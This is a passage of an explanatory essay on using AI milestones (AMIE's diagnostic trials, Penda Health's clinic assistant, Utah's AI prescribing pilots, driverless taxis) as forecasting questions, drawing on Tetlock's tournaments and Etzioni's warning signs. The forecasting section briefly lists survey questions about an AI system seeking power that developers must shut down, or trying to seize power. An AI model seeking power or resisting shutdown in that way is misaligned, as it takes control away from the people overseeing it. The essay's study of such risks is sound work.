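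Unlike Microsoft's cases, some of these scenarios involved patients whose complaint had already gone away, so a system that diagnosed disease in every patient would have lost points. However, the actors worked from scripts with settled answers and could show only signs that a healthy person can fake. The doctors had to keep their cameras off, which probably made it harder to build rapport, but the actors still tended to prefer the doctors for rapport.

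AMIE was also unreliable at recognizing visual signs. In automated tests on short clips, it scored 3% on nystagmus, an involuntary eye movement that can indicate a neurological problem, and 24% on tremors. In one consultation, the patient moved the wrong knee and AMIE didn't detect the mistake. Doctors in a clinic can also feel a lump or listen to a chest, which no video system can do, but the study compared AMIE only with doctors who couldn't do so either.

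Google has also simulated follow-up care. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a text version of AMIE handled 100 multi-visit scenarios, and specialists judged its management reasoning to be at least as good as that of 21 primary care doctors. The return visits were scripted, however, so the study didn't test whether patients would come back.

### AMIE's first real patients

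*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE on real patients instead of actors. The 100 adults in the study had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the visit, while a doctor watched the screen and could step in. The patient's own doctor then received the transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

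The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat. In three cases they added or corrected something, once because AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming. It is encouraging that none of the 100 chats had to be stopped, but the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean many dangerous conversations in a service with thousands of patients.

Eight weeks later, three doctors reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE had listed it among its first seven possibilities for 90% of the patients and among its first three for about 75%. Its first choice was right for 56%. The 91% in the video study came from newer models and different cases, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the use of real patients probably explains part of the gap.

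Even the 90% may be slightly too high. For 52 of the 98 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement, with no test to confirm it. In most cases, that clinician had received AMIE's list before the visit. If the list influenced the clinician, AMIE was partly being compared with its own answers. As that would predict, its accuracy was somewhat higher for these patients.

Raters judged AMIE's lists of diagnoses to be about as good as the doctors', without knowing which were which. They found the doctors' plans for tests and treatment more practical and better value for money. The doctors had an advantage here because they had met the patient and could read AMIE's notes.

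The study also illustrates why a patient's history is often incomplete. It excluded pregnancy and mental health problems, but two people who had booked for something else revealed during the chat that they wanted help with these, which never happens with an exam question. The participants were also probably easier cases than average, since they had to speak English, own a computer and be well enough to wait.

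Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the patients fared better for having talked to AMIE. Google is running a randomised study with the telehealth company Included Health that might settle this, but it was still under way in August 2026, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*. Another Google study, *SymptomAI*, is much larger, with 13,917 participants, but it randomly assigned every participant to one of five AI agents, so it cannot show whether people fare better with an AI agent than without one.

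### Doctors and patients who consult a model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial of whether access to GPT-4 improves doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Fifty American doctors worked through written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had written, scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

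The doctors gained almost nothing from using a model that diagnosed better than they did. Some probably used it like a search engine, asking narrow questions instead of giving it the whole case, and others may have dismissed its answers when these differed from their own. This could change. In a later trial by some of the same researchers, on deciding what to do next for a patient, GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 points. Nagda and colleagues also cite a randomised evaluation in which AI assistance reduced clinically significant errors by cardiologists.

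Members of the public have even more trouble. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK a description of a medical problem and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, and they did no better than the control group at this or at choosing what to do.

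The models' accuracy did not carry over to users for two reasons. Users left out important details, so the model often had incomplete information. And even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, as it did in roughly two-thirds of conversations, many users did not include it in their answer, perhaps because the model had listed several and they could not tell which was right. The first problem is easier to fix, since a system like AMIE asks for missing details, but a better model would not automatically fix the second. The models in this trial are now old, and the participants were not ill, so newer chatbots may well do better. But in this trial, high scores on the case descriptions did not predict how much the models would help users.

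The best evidence on real care comes from Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi. Its assistant, AI Consult, has had two designs. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that the first commented on a visit only when the clinician asked, but a clinician who doesn't know she is making a mistake has no reason to ask. The second reads her notes as she writes them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a likely error that she should look at before going on, though she still makes every decision.

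Penda and OpenAI compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the assistant, which used an OpenAI model, and others did not. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the assistant. Because these were ordinary patients with ordinary complaints, the results are much stronger evidence than tests that use diagnostic puzzles or actors playing patients.

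The Penda study is evidence that the AI reduced errors, but not that it improved patients' health. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so a trial would need about 24,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size. The reviewers also worked from written notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the care. OpenAI had an interest in the result, so an independent replication would be very valuable.

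### Care that no doctor approves first

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It was the first device authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. In the trial behind the decision, staff at ten primary care sites photographed the eyes of 900 people with diabetes. The program correctly flagged 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 89.5% of the rest. If 200 people in a group of 1,000 had more than mild disease, it would catch about 175 of them, miss 25 and send about 84 of the other 800 to a specialist.

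IDx-DR avoids most of what makes diagnosis hard. It looks for one disease in one kind of photograph, so it needs no patient history or examination. Follow-up is also simple. Patients with a positive result are sent to an eye doctor, and those with a negative one are screened again in a year. The program, now called LumineticsCore, has had rivals since 2020, but use has grown slowly. Wu and colleagues (2023) studied American insurance claims and counted only about 15,000 for this kind of screening up to mid-2023, though tens of millions of Americans have diabetes. The milestone was real, but it was a poor sign that machines would soon take over the rest of medicine, just as image-reading software turned out to be a poor sign that they would soon replace radiologists.

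Language models are approaching the same rung through prescriptions. In January 2026, Utah announced that it would let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* said this would happen "without physician involvement", for 190 common medicines at $4 each. But in the pilot's first phase, a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request. The pilot was still in that phase about three months after launch, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office's later *Frequently Asked Questions* does not report a move to the second phase, in which the AI may send refills straight to the pharmacist. It says the agreement ends in October 2026 unless the state extends it. A forecaster who relied on the January headlines would have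 recorded a milestone that Doctronic may never have reached.

Renewing a prescription isn't diagnosis either, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis, but the pilot has produced useful figures. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious. Without the doctors' review, about 65 of every 1,000 requests would have been renewed when a doctor wanted more information first, and about 87 patients would have waited for a doctor unnecessarily.

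Before the launch, Doctronic had told regulators that its system matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That was a different task, but the gap between 99.2% and 91% is a reason to wait for figures from the service itself. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, state officials reply that the reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with one another. If so, replacing a doctor with the software may be no riskier than replacing her with a colleague. But as with Watson for Oncology, agreement doesn't show who was right.

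The reviewers also judged each case from information the AI had gathered, so they could not catch anything it had failed to ask about. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave an example in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. A patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician must work out whether the drug is the cause. The software can also ask about side effects, and may do so more consistently than a busy doctor. It is harder to establish whether it would recognise an important one, and a few hundred routine renewals would probably include very few.

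The first pilot that comes close to "AI doctors", one of Oren Etzioni's warning signs, is for acne. Since 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's app has scanned the faces of patients in Utah, graded their acne, chosen among eight creams and gels and sent the prescription to a pharmacy. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes how supervision is due to shrink. A physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the AI sends them. For the next 400 patients, the physician reviews prescriptions weekly, after they are sent. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

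The second of these stages would put a language-model-era product on the top rung, though only for a condition that patients can see for themselves. The third would leave much less evidence about how well the product works. If ten prescriptions in a month were wrong and a physician checked a random 10% of that month's prescriptions, she would have about a one in three chance of missing all ten. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but not for blood thinners.

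Two other companies received agreements at the same time. August AI will renew existing prescriptions. Expect Fitness goes further in one respect, because its software assigns diagnosis codes for pelvic floor disorders based on a questionnaire and drafts exercise plans, which physical therapists review at first, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

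### Liability and permission to practise

To begin, these companies needed Utah to stop enforcing certain laws against them, usually for a year at a time, rather than a better model. The medical licensing board, which learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards, asked the state in April to suspend the pilot, and the state refused. A suspension would have delayed the milestone without changing what the software can do. The pilots also partly depend on the FDA, because Utah cannot waive federal law. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

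Liability is a separate obstacle. The maker of IDx-DR took out malpractice insurance and accepted responsibility for its program's results, which is easier for a company whose product answers one question. Utah requires companies to carry insurance that covers the AI or to insure themselves, and patients keep the right to sue. But TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, found the Doctronic contract unclear about the company's accountability if an error injured a patient. State officials have since listed clearer liability terms among their changes to the pilot.

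Every prescription in Utah's pilots goes out under the licence of a physician, who may have approved it personally or approved only the protocol that the AI follows. The state hasn't licensed any software to practise medicine. Officials have suggested that an AI might one day earn its own licence, after an evaluation by the FDA and a "digital residency" under state supervision, but this is only one of several ideas they have put to the medical board.

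The physician's name on a prescription can make forecasting questions ambiguous. Nolla's chief executive says that no person writes the app's prescriptions, while the state says that a licensed physician has signed and approved every refill in its renewal pilots, directly or through a protocol. A question about whether AI will prescribe "without a doctor" could resolve either way on the same facts. It would be better to ask how many patients received treatment before any clinician had looked at their individual case, and for which conditions.

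## Forecasting tournaments that use milestones as questions

Counting the patients whom software treats before any clinician reviews their case can settle a forecast, but the count is weak evidence about whether AI will transform the economy. Philip Tetlock's remedy is to ask many such questions together. In his 2015 class, he conceded that the first forecasting tournaments measured accuracy but didn't reward anyone for asking good questions. He mentioned critics who compared this to a drunkard looking for his keys under the lamp post because the light is better there.

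His question of whether China will become more aggressive can't be settled on any particular date, but forecasters in a tournament can predict whether Chinese and Japanese forces will clash over disputed islands, whether China will move against the Philippines at a contested shoal, and how much it will spend on defence. Before the answers are known, people on each side state how likely each outcome is if their view is right and if it is wrong. These estimates give each question a likelihood ratio, so the results move opinion by an amount that everyone accepted in advance.

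Margaret Levi, a political scientist in the class, objected that several decisions, each with its own cause, might not show that a country is aggressive. Tetlock agreed, and claimed only that the answers would favor one side of the debate. He also wanted rival camps to write the questions. Each would submit ten or twenty that it expected to answer well, and a camp that did better on both its own questions and its opponents' would have some claim to victory. The losers could still refuse to change their minds, but they would look foolish.

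### Tetlock's cluster on an AI revolution

Tetlock applied the idea to AI in an interview with Nathan Labenz, *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*. The large question was whether AI is driving a fourth industrial revolution that will disrupt white-collar work by 2040 or 2050, and experts had suggested milestones for it. The first, AlphaGo beating a champion Go player in 2016, had happened, and Tetlock thought it raised the probability "a little bit". The others included driverless Uber cars collecting fares in Las Vegas in 2018, "not just as an experiment", and "Watson MD" beating the world's best diagnosticians in the same year.

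He gave no likelihood ratios for this cluster, so the ones below are invented to show how the method works.

| Milestone and deadline | Result | Chance of this result if the revolution is coming | Chance if it is not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats a champion, 2016 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Driverless Ubers take fares in Las Vegas, 2018 | No | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Watson MD beats the best diagnosticians, 2018 | No | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
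| Software does half of US accounting jobs, 2020 | No | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The ratios multiply to 0.90, which would lower a forecast of 20% to 18%. The one success nearly offsets the three failures, because a revolution due in 2040 or 2050 never required driverless taxis by 2018. Tetlock concluded that the future is coming, "but more slowly than some people might have thought in 2015". That is reasonable as a conclusion about the speed of the change, but these early deadlines are weak evidence about whether it will come at all.

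Tetlock did give ratios for another cluster, on whether autonomous robots would be widely used in war by 2025. Experts assigned a ratio of 2.5 to a Boston Dynamics robot completing an army navigation course without a tether by 2020, and 2.0 to an unmanned aircraft defeating a human pilot in a simulated dogfight by the same year. A program won such a dogfight in a DARPA contest in August 2020.

However, these ratios apply only if the milestone arrives. A ratio of 2.5 could mean that the milestone has a 50% chance if robotic warfare is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. Its absence would then have a ratio of 0.63, which is also informative. The same 2.5 could also come from chances of 5% and 2%, in which case absence would have a ratio of 0.97 and almost certainly nobody would learn anything from the question. Someone choosing questions for a tournament therefore needs both probabilities.

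The ratios also came from the experts' own judgement. In the same interview, Tetlock said that experts are very good at generating questions, but he was less sure about their answers. A likelihood ratio is an answer, and it is unusually hard to prove wrong because history happens only once, so nobody can check how often driverless taxis appear in worlds without an AI revolution.

### The vehicle challenge of 2017 to 2018

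From July 2017 to August 2018, Good Judgment and the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania ran a tournament on the future of cars. Nearly 1,600 people made almost 12,000 forecasts on 17 questions, nine about electric vehicles and eight about autonomous ones. In their year-end report, the organisers classified each result as evidence for or against "disruption".

| Question on autonomous vehicles | Result | Classified as |
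|---|---|---|
| Will Uber settle or lose Waymo's lawsuit over trade secrets before July 2018? | Settled in February | For |
| How many developers' copies of Baidu's driving software will there be on the website GitHub in March 2018? | 2,001 to 3,000 | For |
| Will Waymo launch a driverless service open to the public before July 2018? | Yes, in March | For |
| Will the US president sign a law exempting more autonomous vehicles from safety standards before 2018? | No | Against |
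| Will General Motors test an autonomous vehicle in New York City before April 2018? | No | Against |
| How many crashes involving autonomous vehicles will companies report in California in the first half of 2018? | 26 | Against |
| Will Audi sell or lease a car with its Level 3 system before 20 July 2018? | No | Against |
| How many manufacturers will hold permits for driverless testing in California on 1 July 2018? | None | Against |

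The organisers compared these results with those of a smaller tournament they had run in 2016 to look for a trend. Three of the four questions on autonomous vehicles had favoured disruption in 2016, compared with three of eight in the new tournament, and the organisers concluded that progress had slowed modestly. They saw a clearer slowdown for electric vehicles, where only one of the nine new questions favoured disruption.

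They acknowledged that comparing four questions with eight "perhaps softens the conclusion", but it weakens the conclusion a great deal. Six of the two tournaments' 12 questions on autonomous vehicles favoured disruption. If those six were spread at random among the 12 questions, the four from 2016 would include at least three of them 27% of the time. A difference this large would therefore be quite likely even if nothing had changed.

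The counts also give every question equal weight. A lawsuit settlement counts as much as the launch of a taxi service, although Uber could have settled whether or not driverless cars worked. The crash result may even belong in the other column, because companies that test more cars will usually have more crashes. Moving it would make the score four to four. A question about crashes per mile would have avoided this problem.

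Deadlines also affect the results. California could not approve driverless testing until 2 April 2018, so manufacturers had three months to get a permit before the question about permits closed. Waymo received the first permit that October. Tesla announced a deal to build a factory in Shanghai nine days after the question about a Chinese factory closed with a "no". Both results are correct, but slightly later deadlines would have reversed them, and neither is much evidence that the industry was slowing down.

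The tally of results measures progress relative to the question writers' expectations, so a "no" can also coexist with rapid growth if they set a high threshold. Tesla delivered 1,764 Model 3 cars in the second half of 2017 and about 26,630 in the first half of 2018, a fifteenfold increase. This still fell into the lowest range, "less than 50,000", so the organisers classified it as evidence against disruption. They had also added a second question with finer ranges for the same deliveries, so the same total counted as two of the eight results against electric vehicles.

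A better way to weight the results is to compare them with the crowd's early forecasts. The crowd initially gave General Motors a 70% chance of testing in New York in time, and gave Audi almost no chance of selling its Level 3 car. Both questions resolved "no" and count equally, although only the General Motors result was surprising. The comparison would at least identify surprising results, though these can still be irrelevant to the larger question.

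### How the tournament scored forecasts

Good Judgment uses the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. For a yes-or-no question,

B = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident mistake scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Good Judgment adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these numbers.

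Because the errors are squared, a forecaster minimizes her expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 100%, it rises to 0.30, and if she is overly cautious and reports 60%, it is 0.22. In Tetlock's 2015 class, the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that an intelligence analyst who wants to build a career has a different incentive, because if she claims 100% certainty and turns out to be right, she becomes the person to consult.

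A good score requires both calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and discrimination, which means giving much higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Someone who only ever says 60% or 40% can be perfectly calibrated without being very useful. According to Barbara Mellers, who ran the Good Judgment Project with Tetlock, the best forecasters were furthest ahead in discrimination.

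On Good Judgment's doubled scale, the top ten forecasters in the vehicle challenge averaged between 0.13 and 0.36, while the median forecasters on the same questions scored between 0.34 and 0.43. Three of the ten had also made the top ten in 2016, which suggests that their results were partly due to skill.

The crowd ended up favouring the correct answer on 15 of the 17 questions, but this overstates its foresight, because many questions become easy as the deadline approaches. For early warning, the first forecasts matter more than the final ones, and the crowd started out optimistic on six of the eight questions about autonomous vehicles. On the New York test, it stayed at 70% until the end of 2017 and reached zero only on the day the question closed.

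### The crowd's miss on Waymo

One of the two misses was the question most relevant to driverless taxis. In November 2017, the crowd thought Waymo had about a 75% chance of launching "a driverless transportation service open to the public" before July 2018. The estimate fell to about 50% by the end of the year and 15% by February, as forecasters worried about legal liability and public mistrust. On 13 March the organisers resolved the question as "yes".

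The crowd's last forecast had a Brier score of (0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225, or 1.445 on Good Judgment's scale. Someone who had answered 50% throughout would have scored 0.25 on the first scale. But a single bad score doesn't show that 15% was a bad forecast, since events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven.

Almost everyone was at least 80% sure of one answer or the other, so the 15% average did not represent what most people thought. It was low because the sceptics outnumbered the believers. If the believers said 90% and the sceptics 5%, about one forecaster in eight was a believer. The 370 people who answered this question made only 547 forecasts, so most probably never revised their first one. Mellers had told the 2015 class that frequent updating was strongly associated with accuracy.

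Such a split would be expected if people were answering different questions, and the detailed rules made that easy. They counted volunteers selected by Waymo for its Early Rider Program as "the public" and allowed an employee in the car as long as he wasn't in the driver's seat. A few trips by volunteers with an employee in the back would therefore be enough for a "yes".

By the stricter definition of a driverless taxi used here, Waymo reached the milestone in October 2020, 27 months after the deadline, so a forecaster who took "open to the public" literally was right to be sceptical. If the question had used that definition, the same 15% forecast would have scored 0.0225 instead of 0.7225, and the tally for autonomous vehicles would have been two for disruption and six against.

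The organisers called the question "a good learning opportunity" and attributed the miss to the crowd's pessimism, but the wording seems at least as much to blame. The crowd's other miss had a similar cause. Forecasters predicted Tesla's deliveries using a Bloomberg tracker that estimated production. They settled on 36,000 to 43,000 cars, but the correct number was 28,394.

### Choosing questions by how much they would change a forecast

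The vehicle challenge took its topics from the news and from whatever could be resolved with public data. McCaslin and colleagues, including Tetlock, instead tried to select questions for their relevance to a larger one, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. Their method would also work for a question about economic transformation.

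Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. Each gave a probability of extinction and named events that would change it substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The researchers arranged these events in a conditional tree, in which each branch shows how the forecast would change if an event occurred. They also turned the events into 75 questions with written resolution criteria.

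To compare the questions, they calculated the value of information, or how far a person expects the answer to move her forecast. Call the current probability of the large outcome u. It becomes u₁ if the milestone arrives and u₀ if it doesn't, and the milestone itself has probability m. Then

VOI = m × D(u₁, u) + (1 − m) × D(u₀, u)

where D measures the distance between the new forecast and the old one:

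D(q, u) = q ln(q/u) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − u))

D is zero if the forecast doesn't move, and it grows faster than the size of the move. A question has the highest possible value if its answer would settle the matter completely. That maximum is −u ln u − (1 − u) ln(1 − u), and dividing a question's value by it gives the share of the uncertainty that the question is expected to remove.

In the opening driverless-taxi example, the forecaster's numbers are u = 0.20, m = 0.56, u₁ = 0.286 and u₀ = 0.091. D is 0.0210 for the rise to u₁ and 0.0445 for the fall to u₀, so the value of information is 0.56 × 0.0210 + 0.44 × 0.0445 = 0.0313. The maximum for a 20% forecast is 0.5004, so she expects the answer to the taxi question to remove about 6.3% of her uncertainty.

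If she thought the taxis nearly as likely without a transformation as with one (0.75 against 0.80), the figure would be only 0.2%. The rare milestone in the same example would nearly triple her forecast if it occurred, but it probably never will, so its figure is 2.3%, well below the original figure for the taxis.

### How deployment questions ranked

Eight superforecasters, who on average put the risk of extinction at 0.25%, spent about a minute rating each of the 75 questions, then about 20 minutes on each of the 13 that passed this filter. Eleven experts, whose average estimate was 17%, each rated a few of the 13. The superforecasters then rated two more of the original questions and eight popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, for a total of 23. The table gives the average share of the maximum for some of these questions.

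| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI accidentally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response does not reduce the risk | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI cuts many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years to 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
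| No AI system is both generally capable and demonstrably aligned with human intentions by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI does the whole job of senior executives, or research productivity exceeds its 1930 level, by 2050 | 0.26% | 1.12% |
| AI buys goods and services by itself on a large scale by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

None of the 23 questions was about driving or diagnosis. The closest were about commercial deployment. Superforecasters ranked the question about revenue from deep learning third, the one about executives twelfth, and the one about autonomous purchasing twentieth. The experts were more interested in purchasing, ranking it second among the questions for 2030. Both groups generally thought they would learn more from signs of harm or loss of control than from AI taking over another kind of paid work.

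A question's value of information depends on the larger question it is meant to inform, so the same milestone can be useful in one debate and nearly useless in another. Someone worried about extinction wants to know whether people can control AI, and a safe driverless taxi fleet is only slightly relevant to that. This does not imply that driverless taxis are poor indicators of economic change. For a forecast about jobs or growth, purchasing by AI might well have ranked near the top.

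The ratings are also fragile. The second question in the table ranks where it does mostly because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise his estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. By the formula above, his answers score 25% of the maximum. Without him, the average would drop from 3.55% to about 0.5%. So few people took part that no difference between any two of the main questions was statistically significant.

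One comparison did reach statistical significance. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold. Popular questions, such as whether a language model would win at chess or AI would make a film, scored close to zero. This isn't very surprising, since people on those sites choose questions that interest them, and nobody had asked them to pick ones relevant to extinction. But it is a reason not to treat a milestone as important just because thousands of people are forecasting it.

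The experts also judged questions for 2050 and 2070 far more informative than those for 2030 (5.9% of the maximum versus 0.6%). If they are right, the milestones that would change their minds most may come too late to be of much use.

All these numbers depend on people knowing how they would react to events that have not happened. Many participants at first gave answers that could not all be true. For example, if extinction has a 1% chance overall and a milestone has a 20% chance, the risk of extinction after the milestone cannot be 10%, because the chance of both happening would then be 2%. The survey software caught such errors, but it couldn't check whether a consistent answer accurately predicted the person's future opinion. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again in 2030, when the first questions resolve.

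There is already some evidence that forecasters change their opinions for reasons other than the milestones. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two of seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of the risk of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, although none of the milestones had occurred. They may have been reacting to the AI news of those months, or thinking through the scenarios may have changed their minds.

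### Combining the questions in a cluster

The study also examined how forecasts change when several milestones occur together. Tetlock's clusters require forecasts for such combinations, and simple multiplication handles them badly. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of extinction for each of the 16 possible combinations of answers to four of the highest-rated questions. Their average estimate would rise to 10.7 times its current level if all four milestones occurred and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did.

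Multiplying the forecasters' separate answers gives an impossible result. On average, they said that the four milestones would raise the risk by factors of 23.2, 13.4, 2.4 and 1.9. Together these factors multiply to over 1,400, which would turn a risk of 0.25% into a probability of more than 350%. The product is too high partly because a few extreme answers inflate the averages, and partly because the milestones overlap. Someone who already knew that AI had killed a million people would raise their estimate less on learning that a system had tried to seize power than someone who didn't.

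Asking about every combination solves this problem, but each added question doubles the number of forecasts. Four questions need 16 forecasts, ten would need 1,024, and the 17 questions in the vehicle challenge would need 131,072. A practical cluster therefore has to be small, or its designers have to assume that some of the questions don't affect one another. For driverless taxis and machine diagnosis, there are only four combinations, so a forecaster could state directly what she would believe if both arrived, if either arrived alone, or if neither did.

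### Forecasts that will soon come due

It is uncertain how far ahead this kind of forecasting can work. In a later session of the 2015 class, Tetlock reported that in his earlier tournaments hardly anyone could beat chance by much on questions five years ahead, and those who did were no better than simple extrapolation. He recommended indicators that forecasters revise from year to year.

A 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues looked much further ahead, with a median forecast that machines would be able to drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027. The question was about feasibility, not adoption. In spring 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. The forecast isn't wrong yet and may turn out to be close.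 But self-driving trucks would have to beat human drivers on cost as well as safety, and an observer's wages make that difficult.

The same researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, only a year before it could drive a truck. ChatGPT could write a passable one at the end of 2022. Anyone who used the survey's truck forecast to estimate when software could write would have guessed several years too late.

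In 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. Waymo's share in late 2026 is probably between 0.8% and 0.9%, so it would have to grow about 2.2-fold every year for four years to reach 20%. At the 50% annual growth that California recorded in September, the share would reach only about 4%. If it grew tenfold every two years, as Waymo's rides did until early 2026, it would pass 20% well before the end of 2030.

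## Oren Etzioni's warning signs of human-level AI

In February 2020 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, listed four achievements that would be warning signs of human-level AI, including self-driving cars and AI doctors. Unlike the experts in Tetlock's clusters, he gave no probabilities or deadlines. In his MIT Technology Review article, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization", he used the signs to argue that it was too early to worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The online post *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”* reprints the article with a critic's comments between the paragraphs.

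Etzioni found the debate over when human-level AI would arrive unproductive and wanted to make it more empirical. In *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), an interview with the research institute Stanford HAI, he said he had grown tired of hearing one side say that it was a long way off and the other reply that it could happen in five years. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* welcomed his list of warning signs as a middle path between treating the danger as immediate and dismissing it.

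### The argument and the thresholds

His argument has three premises:

1. Recognisable achievements will come before human-level AI.
2. None of them has happened yet.
3. Once one does, there will be "ample time" to design robust off-switches and to decide what AI must never do.

If all three are true, people can safely wait for a sign before they prepare. Etzioni thought that worrying any earlier distracted from existing problems, such as discrimination in credit scoring and AI's effect on employment.

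The first sign Etzioni listed is a machine that formulates its own learning problems. He compared the machine learning of the time to a penguin chick, which swallows what its parents have caught and chewed. People chose the problem, prepared the data and defined success, and the machine did only the statistical work at the end. In the Stanford interview, he specified that the program would have to decide what to learn, label the data and write its own loss function, the formula that scores its errors. John Etchemendy, who interviewed him, thought this was the best sign on the list.

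Etzioni supported deploying limited self-driving cars as soon as they reduced accidents, but he would not count driverless cars as a warning sign until they drove as well as people do, including in unusual situations such as a wheelchair user crossing the street. He believed software could already read scans with superhuman accuracy, but an AI doctor would also have to interview patients, consider complications, consult colleagues and approximate human doctors "across a wide range of tasks and unanticipated circumstances".

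The remaining sign is a limited version of the Turing test. In the full test, a person tries to tell from conversation whether they are talking to a machine. Etzioni rejected the full test as a warning because he thought a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence. As an example of the limited version, he told Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large and asked what to do, but Alexa didn't know. The example is based on Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to work out what a word like "it" refers to. Etzioni would count the sign as having appeared once Alexa could have "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic".

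Etzioni also refused to count victories at games, because he credited AlphaGo's win to the people who had designed it. Tetlock's experts had accepted that win as a milestone. Etzioni specified no test or judge for any of his thresholds, so his signs are closer to the items on Tetlock's slide than to proper forecasting questions.

### The replies

The critic mainly disputes the premise that a warning would leave ample time to prepare. Preparing for human-level AI might take many years, so it should begin before any warning. If the necessary safety research takes 15 years and human-level AI arrives ten years after the first sign, anyone who waits for the sign will finish five years too late. Writing as Covid began to spread, the critic compared Etzioni's advice to refusing to fund disease control until there is a local epidemic. A reader commented on the post that knowing which lines of AI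 research are likely to lead to safe systems would also help, but only if people learn this long before those systems are close.

Etzioni introduced the signs as evidence that superintelligence was "around the corner", but then said they would leave ample time before it arrived. Both claims can be true only if "around the corner" means quite far off. This is a serious problem for his conclusion, even if he chose the right signs.

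In another reply, a critic disputed the premise that the signs will come before human-level AI. The critic pointed out that Etzioni had no historical data on the order in which AI achievements arrive and was relying on intuition as much as the people he accused of speculating. If AI can reach human level in most intellectual work without learning to drive, people waiting for driverless cars will get no warning.

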